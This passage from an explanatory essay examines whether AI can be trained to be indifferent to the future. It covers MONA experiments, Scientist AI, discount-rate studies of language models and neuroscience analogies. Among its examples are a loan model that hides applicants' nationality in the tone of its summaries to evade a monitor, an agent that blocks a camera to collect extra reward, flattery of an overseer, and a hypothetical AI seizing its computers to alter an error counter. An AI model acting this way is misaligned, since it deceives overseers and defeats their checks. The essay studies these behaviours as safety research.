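The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

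The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor hardly ever penalised either of them (the average penalty was less than 0.002 out of a possible 1). The ordinary model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. When a teacher with almost no money left after expenses was Welsh, the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that her thin margin needed careful consideration. Swapping nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not change the MONA model's.

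The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every other step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to push in only one. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Agents trained over a long horizon learned to do this, while fully myopic agents with good approval did not.

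*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the DeepMind team released for a neural network in this environment. The ordinarily trained agent behaved as intended in 7.7 percent of episodes, and blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent. The MONA agent never did that, and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Ordinary training led to the hack in only two of the DeepMind team's three runs.

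### What the method costs and where the concern goes

MONA almost always earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the total. That was an advantage in these environments, where the extra reward came from cheating, but it would be a loss in others. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think developers can still usually detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

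The method also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. It could also flatter the overseer into approving a bad action.

In a MONA system, the overseer supplies the concern for the future. If a chemical plant's AI can predict that a cheap process will contaminate the groundwater in 20 years, but the overseer doesn't think of groundwater, nothing in the training reward discourages the process. The AI's better forecast would go unused unless the overseer asked for it before deciding what to approve. The researchers suggest that agents could explain their actions first, but warn that this makes it easier to mislead the overseer.

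The overseer must also judge actions by forecasting their results rather than by observing them. As a shortcut in the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The summarising model soon learned to pass on the nationality through its tone again, this time to the frozen copy. Even a prediction market could reward this cheating, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning it.

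Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid environment with a learned one. The learned overseer estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to the hack, and used the difference as its approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the method is safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to hack. Heath's training runs also lasted no more than 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring back the hack.

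### How long-term aims could arise anyway

If MONA works as designed, it removes a reason for training to produce long-term plans. The agent could still come to care about the future in other ways, so MONA doesn't guarantee that the agent will be myopic.

The approval itself is one possible source of long-term goals. Suppose a reviewer rewards an AI for each new software feature according to how many users it will probably attract next year. The AI may learn to predict that number and choose features accordingly. It will earn much the same reward whether it cares about today's review or next year's users, so the training can't distinguish between the two. Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of training in his report *Scheming AIs* and adds that human forecasts are too vague to specify a single long-term goal. A reviewer may be able to tell that a plan will make a company successful in three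 years but not whether it will harm other people. An AI that wants success and doesn't care about the harm could then score as well as one that does.

Training on long tasks may also encourage longer-term aims. Carlsmith points out that a system rewarded for results after a month isn't directly pushed to care about the year five trillion, and would lose reward if it sacrificed this month's results for the distant future. But practice at reasoning about distant consequences might make it easier for training to produce an aim with no time limit. He describes part of this argument as a hazy intuition.

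Some researchers argue that training tends to favour simple aims, and that an aim without a time limit is simpler than one with a limit. For example, "collect stamps" is shorter than "collect stamps until midnight". This is a reason to expect aims with no time limit, but not to expect a limit of a month rather than five minutes. Carlsmith doubts that five minutes is meaningfully simpler than a month.

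Developers can also select for long-term aims without meaning to. For example, they might reward 100 stamp-collecting AIs for the stamps they collect each day, but replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50 every 50 days. An AI that spends today finding a good dealer loses some reward today but may be among the best after 50 days, so the copying favours patience even though the daily reward doesn't. In experiments, David Krueger and colleagues found that adding such an outer loop sometimes made learners non-myopic. They also found the effect in a simple learner without an outer loop.

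A language model could acquire long-term aims by imitation, since people have such aims and the model learns to continue what they write. If someone asks it how a particular executive would run a business, a good imitation will include the executive's plans for the next decade.

More worryingly, training could favour long-term aims because they make a flawed system behave better for now. The ordering system that cares only about today over-orders and loses reward. If a small change made it care about next year, it would order sensibly until the developers stopped watching, and so earn more reward during training. Correcting its aim would also increase its reward, but might require a larger change.

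Finally, a myopic agent could still act as if it were patient. In the button example, an agent might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if both hold back, it gets 0, so it holds back for the sake of its own score. In another version, from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past that step expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that never reason in these ways, but a capable agent might replace that decision rule with one that scores higher.

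Apart from Krueger's experiments, these are mostly arguments about what training might do, and some of them conflict. For example, myopic training should discourage an agent from leaving the button unpressed for its predecessor's sake, because the predecessor has already acted and pressing the button earns a point.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build a system that only predicts, and to train it without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in 2025. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a more formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio founded.

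The system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given its training data. Software would first rewrite that data to separate facts from what people say. If a web page claims that a medicine is safe, the rewritten data would record who claimed it and when, and treat the medicine's safety as something to estimate. The system would then have to explain why people say things, including why they express goals, rather than learn to talk as they do. This is meant to prevent it from acquiring goals by imitation.

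In the Scientist AI design, the predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and the developers would never select a version of it because of what happened after people used its forecasts. The design has these restrictions because a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system rewarded when its forecasts came true could learn to choose whichever outcome was easier to bring about. The predictor would estimate what would follow from each announcement, and separate software that people can inspect would decide which one to make.

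That software would also use the predictor as a safety check. Before releasing an answer or allowing another AI's action, it would estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase were too large, it would block the answer or action.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one, and show that under certain assumptions:

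probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because causing a disaster would usually take many coordinated false answers, each underestimating the danger, and very few predictors would give exactly those answers by chance. They expect C to be small because training does not reward a predictor for its effects on the world.

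The bound depends on the accuracy of these two numbers, and sceptics are most likely to dispute C. Anyone who thinks that training readily creates hidden aims will expect C to be large. Several routes to long-term aims depend on rewards for actions, which this predictor wouldn't receive, but a hidden aim could still arise in another way. The researchers reply that an aim strong enough to cause a disaster would show up in the predictor's explanations or make its answers measurably worse. They accept that the predictor might also hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their safeguards only partly address this.

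No one can test the whole design yet. The July paper lists what the rewriting software must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. The safety argument also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, malicious inputs, or systems in which several predictors interact. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a useful component but argues that it needs independent verification and operational controls.

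The argument also doesn't cover agents that other people build from the predictor. A programmer could ask it which of 1,000 actions would make a company richest in ten years, then write a loop that carries out the best one. The predictor would still be indifferent to the result, but the whole system would pursue it. As with MONA, the safety of such a system depends on what the people and software around the predictor give weight to.

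### How language models choose between sooner and later

Existing language models were not designed to be indifferent to the future, and researchers have begun to give them the same choices about money that they give people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a sum now and a larger sum later. The table compares the models' discount rates with those from an earlier study of people.

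| Respondent | Discount rate (k, per day) | Value now of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | $30 |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $18 |

A second test undercut the impression that the models are very patient and showed that one discount rate can't describe their choices. The researchers took each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point where the two Qwen models changed their choice. When told to reason first, Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. The models were just as erratic when the researchers asked them to answer as a person dependent on heroin. In that role, Qwen3-4B preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but switched when the later sum rose to $925, with almost the same reasoning both times.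 Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, giving practice in self-control as the reason.

Other studies also found unstable preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between sums of around 20 cents, and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, changed their choices by nearly as much as the test allowed. Some of the others gave the same answer whatever the instructions, some gave varying answers to the same question, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not consistently become more willing to wait when waiting paid more or took less time.

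Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The researchers asked the models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them when the results would count. If the results count in two years, only the $20,000 will arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, chose the larger sum in about half of these cases because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. The largest commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were right at least 95 percent of the time.

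The researchers suspect that the Claude models were following a crude rule, "under ten years means the earlier option", rather than reasoning about the deadline. But the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would make the same choices. The questions without a deadline are better evidence of a weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum every time when it was listed second, but only 23 percent of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90 percent of the time in either order, so at least some models have a fairly stable default.

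All these choices were hypothetical, and a language model has no use for money. Its answers may reflect what people tend to write about saving, or the character it is playing. They are therefore poor evidence of how much weight the model would give to later results while running a business or a long software project.

### Finding and changing a time horizon inside a model

Researchers can look inside a language model more directly than inside a brain. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied internal activity from one run of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into another run with a different time horizon, to see which parts changed the model's choice. Several methods pointed to the middle and later layers, especially one attention component in layer 24 (attention components move information between parts of the text). A simple classifier using the activity in layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term content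 with 99.2 percent accuracy.

The activity also ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, this graded information became a simple preference for the short-term or the long-term option. The model represented the length of a deadline in fairly fine detail, yet in the investment test it often chose money that would arrive too late.

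The researchers could also shift the preference by adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22, which multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the opposite pattern moved its answers towards immediate problems. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, which come before the layer where the preference was easiest to read. Strengthening the pattern by only a fifth made the model's writing worse.

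This is an early sign that developers might be able to adjust a model's time preference directly, but the evidence comes from one small model and mostly one kind of financial question. The same layers carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been. A change in the model's answers also doesn't show that its concern for the future changed while its foresight stayed the same. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the altered model still predicts distant outcomes as accurately as before.

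### The demand for agents with long-term goals

Even if developers learn to build myopic agents, they may not want to sell them. Carlsmith expects strong demand for AI that pursues goals such as making a company as profitable as possible over the next year. Training an AI on thousands of year-long attempts would take too long, so developers may instead reward short-term actions that seem likely to lead to long-term profit, which could instil long-term aims. Safety training may also encourage long-term aims. A developer who trains a model to refuse to help with a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

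Carlsmith argues that short-sighted systems could still do much of this work. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for the next step, reward it at once if the step looks good, and repeat. The AI needs to care only about the next reward, while the person supplies the long-term goal. This works if people can recognise a good and lawful step that they couldn't have thought of themselves. Otherwise, the AI will learn to suggest steps that merely look good.

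He also thinks that many useful safety tasks, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, don't require long-term goals. But he accepts that a system that needs a person to approve every step may lose out to one that pursues the goal on its own, and he thinks people may well train the second kind anyway.

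## What the human cases show about indifferent AI

In a 2022 online discussion of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, people argued about whether an AI could think about the long term without caring about it. One participant, TekhneMakre, accepted that such a system could exist but argued that nobody knows how to separate thinking about consequences from caring about them. TekhneMakre added that if developers simply searched for programs that think about the long term, the first thousand they found would care about it too.

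Part of the argument is that knowledge learned for a short-term task can also apply over much longer periods. An AI that has to move a rock in the next minute will model it as a solid object that keeps its shape, and that model works just as well for the next century. TekhneMakre thought the skill of getting things done carries over in the same way, so a system that learns it for short-term purposes could easily end up with long-term purposes.

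Others replied that intelligence and goals are independent. An AI could always prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute, however well it understood the paperclip factory. Someone also pointed out that plenty of people are clever and short-sighted. TekhneMakre answered that an AI this short-sighted is possible but very unnatural, and that developers can't get one just by choosing what to reward.

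The replies miss TekhneMakre's point, because they discuss which minds could exist and TekhneMakre was talking about which ones a search is likely to find. Another participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should end up matching reality, for example the rate at which paperclips decay. But that rate is a forecast of how many paperclips will survive, and an agent that discounts only for decay still cares fully about every one that does.

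*Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, an essay from the same year, gives several reasons why thinking and caring might be hard to separate. To understand something new, a mind has to connect it with what it already knows and keep extending it to new cases. This requires something that asks questions and decides what to investigate. A computer simulation of a coffee cup does none of this. A developer who searches for a program that keeps coming to understand new things will therefore probably find an agent. New concepts can also make old goals ambiguous, although the essay suggests that an agent might avoid this by acting on new knowledge only when it can describe the results clearly in its old terms.

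The essay uses "values" to cover almost any way that part of a mind controls the rest of it or the world. In that sense every forecaster has values, since it has to choose what to work on next. Caring what the world will be like in 20 years is much more specific, and the essay gives less reason to expect it.

### Solving long-term problems for short-term reasons

In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed about whether an optimiser that cares only about its current task can solve problems whose solutions reach years ahead. Yudkowsky endorsed TekhneMakre's summary of his view, which was that an AI whose plans bring about particular distant results must have reasoned about those results. For example, if someone has to get to a shop and either of two roads may be closed, a plan that always works must take a different road depending on which one is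 closed, so the planner has to consider closures. A plan to change the world has to deal with far more possible problems.

Hubinger agreed, but didn't think the AI had to care about the results. He imagined an AI whose only aim is to give the answer a trustworthy person would give. To do this well, it would have to understand how that person reasons about the distant future. But it would achieve its aim as soon as it gave the answer, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for an advantage later.

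Critics thought this only moved the danger elsewhere. If the person the AI imitates would sometimes deceive people, a good imitation would too. Hubinger proposed imitating somebody who wouldn't. Yudkowsky replied that developers won't have such faithful copies in time, and that imperfect copies would become deadly when scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted that a system that merely behaves like the person isn't safe, because training may have given it a different goal that happens to produce similar answers. He also accepted that a system able to reason about distant consequences would tend to have goals about them by default, though not necessarily.

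People therefore disagree less about what is possible than about how to achieve it. Hubinger thought the hardest part would be making sure that training produced the right kind of system. TekhneMakre thought this kind of system was so unnatural that finding it would be a large part of the alignment problem.

### Possible minds and likely ones

Psychologists tested what EVR, the accountant with frontal damage, could foresee. This makes him better evidence that a mind can model the future without caring about it than the clever, short-sighted people in the online argument. He is still imperfect evidence, because he may have had trouble comparing options of any kind.

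EVR's case doesn't help predict what training will produce, because he learned about the world before the tumour and the surgery damaged his brain. To do anything similar, an AI developer would have to train a far-sighted system and then disable part of it. The human cases therefore support editing a finished model, as researchers have begun to try with small language models, more than they support training an indifferent one from the start.

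Psychopathy usually develops without an obvious injury, which might make it more relevant to training, but the experiments gave no good reason to think that people with psychopathy care less than other offenders about their own later rewards. Evolution also favoured people who provided for their future and their children, so the rarity of completely indifferent people is weak evidence about networks trained to predict text.

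### Whether an indifferent adviser would be any good

EVR managed his life disastrously after his surgery, but he had just as much trouble choosing a restaurant for the same evening. His failures are therefore weak evidence that indifference to the future makes a mind incompetent, or that it would make an AI too incompetent to be useful.

An adviser also needs fewer abilities than someone managing their own life. EVR did well on Saver's tasks, and a forecasting AI would be in a similar position, because someone else would choose the question and act on the answer.

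Even so, a good forecast can take a lot of work. An AI writing a long report on a proposed dam has to give some weight to finishing it, or it may get stuck on one detail, as EVR did when sorting documents. It would need to care about results for the hours or days the job takes, but nothing in the human cases suggests that it would need to care about what happens over the century its forecast covers.

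An adviser that only answers questions could also leave out something important. Habib's professor, who lost his drive after small strokes, gave sensible answers but never started a conversation. An AI like him might predict that the dam's reservoir will fill with silt in 40 years and not mention it because nobody asked.

Indifference to the future wouldn't make a system harmless, either. Suppose developers train an AI to copy experts' business plans, and its only goal becomes lowering the number in its computer's memory that records its current errors. It would have no reason to plan a takeover of its computers next year. But if its ordinary work happened to give it control of them, it might change the number at once. Similarly, immediate rewards attracted Peters and D'Esposito's patients with orbitofrontal damage much more strongly than even slightly delayed ones.

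### Limiting what an AI can picture

A developer might try to make an AI indifferent by preventing it from simulating the future in detail. K.C.'s choices suggest that this wouldn't be enough. He could barely picture tomorrow, but he gave normal weight to money he would receive later, apparently because he knew enough facts about money and time. Language models also encode such facts, so removing a model's ability to simulate events might make its forecasts worse without reducing its concern for the future.

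K.C. could imagine normally for the 30 years before his accident, and may have learned then that money is often worth waiting for. A system that had never simulated anything in detail might not acquire the same concern for later rewards. But relying on this would be risky, because even a model-free agent, which predicts no events, can learn to give up small rewards for larger ones later.

The experiments with cues raise the opposite worry, that a vivid forecast could create concern for the future. Healthy people often became more patient after imagining a pleasant future event, although they learned nothing new about the money on offer. Imagining an event may not have this effect on an AI. In a planner with a separate discount factor, a more detailed forecast changes the planner's choices only if it contains new information about the reward. In a large neural network, nobody knows in advance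 how separate the forecast and the preference are.

Developers could test for such a route by giving a model the same facts about a later outcome, once as a dry list and once as a vivid story, and checking whether its choices differ. A language model might respond to the story only because people in its training data do, but that would still be a problem for anyone who depended on its indifference.

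### A learned model steered by separate rewards

How far the comparison with patients holds depends partly on where human concern comes from. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, says he thinks that more than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, starts life producing useless output and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that steer this learning with rewards and other signals. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in roughly the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in autumn, while the person's rewards them for gaining status.

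A squirrel can prepare for winter without caring about it if burying a nut is rewarding in itself. In that case, evolution has built the long-term benefit into an immediate reward, much as the overseer in MONA does by approving steps that will be useful later.

On this account, a designer could give the same learner very different rewards, and it would learn many of the same facts but care about different things. Byrnes says he has known sociopaths who understood ethics well enough to pass a quiz on it but weren't motivated by it. These are personal impressions, but the point doesn't depend on them. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer learns that people who queue there get ice cream, but has a reason to join them only if he already wants some.

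The brain-injured patients are a poor test of Byrnes's account. The ventromedial cortex, hippocampus and striatum all belong to the part of the brain that learns, so damage to them can leave the innate reward circuits intact. If Byrnes is right, EVR may have lost something learned, such as the somatic markers that Damasio describes.

Byrnes also thinks that a learner needs some drives to become intelligent. Without an innate tendency to attend to things like speech and faces, a curious system might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Developers could probably turn curiosity off later, because a knowledgeable system would still seek information to achieve its other goals. None of these early drives involves caring about the distant future, so his account allows for a well-informed system that doesn't care about it.

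Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way in *A Thousand Brains* but concludes, in Byrnes's paraphrase, that an artificial cortex would have no goals of its own and would be no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build only the cortex. He argues that developers want systems that do things, so they will add rewards, and the danger depends on which rewards they add.

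Any two-part theory of this kind also resembles the "triune brain", the discredited theory that evolution added newer layers on top of a reptilian brain. Byrnes rejects that theory and argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both his subsystems. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis, but its author had proposed a related idea in 2016 and so was already sympathetic.

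### Where an AI's competence comes from

Byrnes's account implies that designers could build an AI that doesn't care about the future, but he doubts it would be very powerful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by searching for actions that fulfil its desires about the future, as reinforcement-learning agents do, or by imitating people.

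Byrnes thinks that language models mostly imitate, and he illustrates this with rough guesses about a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, learning to predict text raises this to 0.1 percent, and later training raises it to 30 percent. Learning from text therefore contributes 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. One of his readers objected that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, so imitation may matter less than it did.

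A language model can acquire concern through imitation in a way that a human observer doesn't. A woman who hears her neighbour talk about saving for old age learns about her neighbour without automatically starting to talk the same way. A language model that learns to predict the neighbour's words also learns to produce them, so it can pick up what looks like concern for the future as it learns about the neighbour. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to avoid this.

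Some of Byrnes's readers are hopeful because a model that learns to make discoveries by imitating people might also learn their restraint, and reinforcement learning could then build on human goals without replacing them. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To keep making progress, they would need some way to select good new ideas, and he thinks the selection would have to depend on what the ideas achieve. The influence of the original human text would gradually fade.

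This is a reason to expect long-running systems to care about results, but it doesn't establish how far ahead. Selecting a scientific theory because it predicts tomorrow's experiment is very different from selecting it because it will make the system powerful in ten years. It is still unknown whether a system that learns only to explain data could go far beyond human knowledge.

### Learning about consequences without minding them

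Patients injured in infancy raise the possibility that a mind has to care about consequences to learn what they are. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes Taber-Thomas and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged 50 hypothetical scenarios. Those with ventromedial damage from before the age of five were the most willing to break a moral rule or hurt someone for their own benefit, for example by harming an annoying boss. People injured later in childhood were less willing, and those injured as adults answered much like healthy people. Like Damasio's group, the researchers suspect that early damage interferes with social learning.

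Participants said what they would do in each scenario, not what would happen afterwards, so their answers are weak evidence about forecasting. The patients injured early also usually accepted lying to protect others from physical harm. They seem to have understood other people's welfare but given it too little weight against their own.

Another explanation doesn't involve learning from feelings. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant brain areas may need a healthy ventromedial region to develop normally, so early damage could affect much more of the brain than the injured tissue. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites research in which earlier injuries had milder effects on general cognition but worse effects on social and moral reasoning. A general loss of intelligence is therefore an unlikely explanation,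 but a wider disruption of social development remains plausible.

A language model can get around the problem in a way that a child can't, by learning from the writing of millions of people who cared what happened to them. Training corrects its wrong predictions whether or not it cares about the events, though it would still miss things that people seldom write down. An indifferent system that had to learn by acting, like the impatient planner that never waits, would have a harder time.

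### Very little concern is not the same as none

Human patients also fall well short of the complete indifference to the future that some AI researchers want in an AI. Sellitto and colleagues' orbitofrontal patients valued €40 in a month at about €12, or 30 percent. If their choices follow the usual hyperbolic discount curve, k is about 0.078 per day, and a reward ten years away keeps about 0.35 percent of its value. An AI that discounted this steeply would still give up a reward today for one 300 times as large in ten years, and control of a government might easily be worth that much to it.

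How much a distant reward is worth to the patients depends on the shape of the curve. If value instead fell to 30 percent of its previous level every month, as it would with a fixed discount factor, only about 10⁻⁶³ of it would remain after ten years, and no realistic prize could make up for that. One month of data can't show which curve the patients would follow over a decade, and tests of AI have a similar problem. In the button test, an agent that presses the button when it would lose 10 points in the next episode might not press it if it would lose 10,000. A test with only small later losses could therefore make a system with a little concern for the future look as if it had none.
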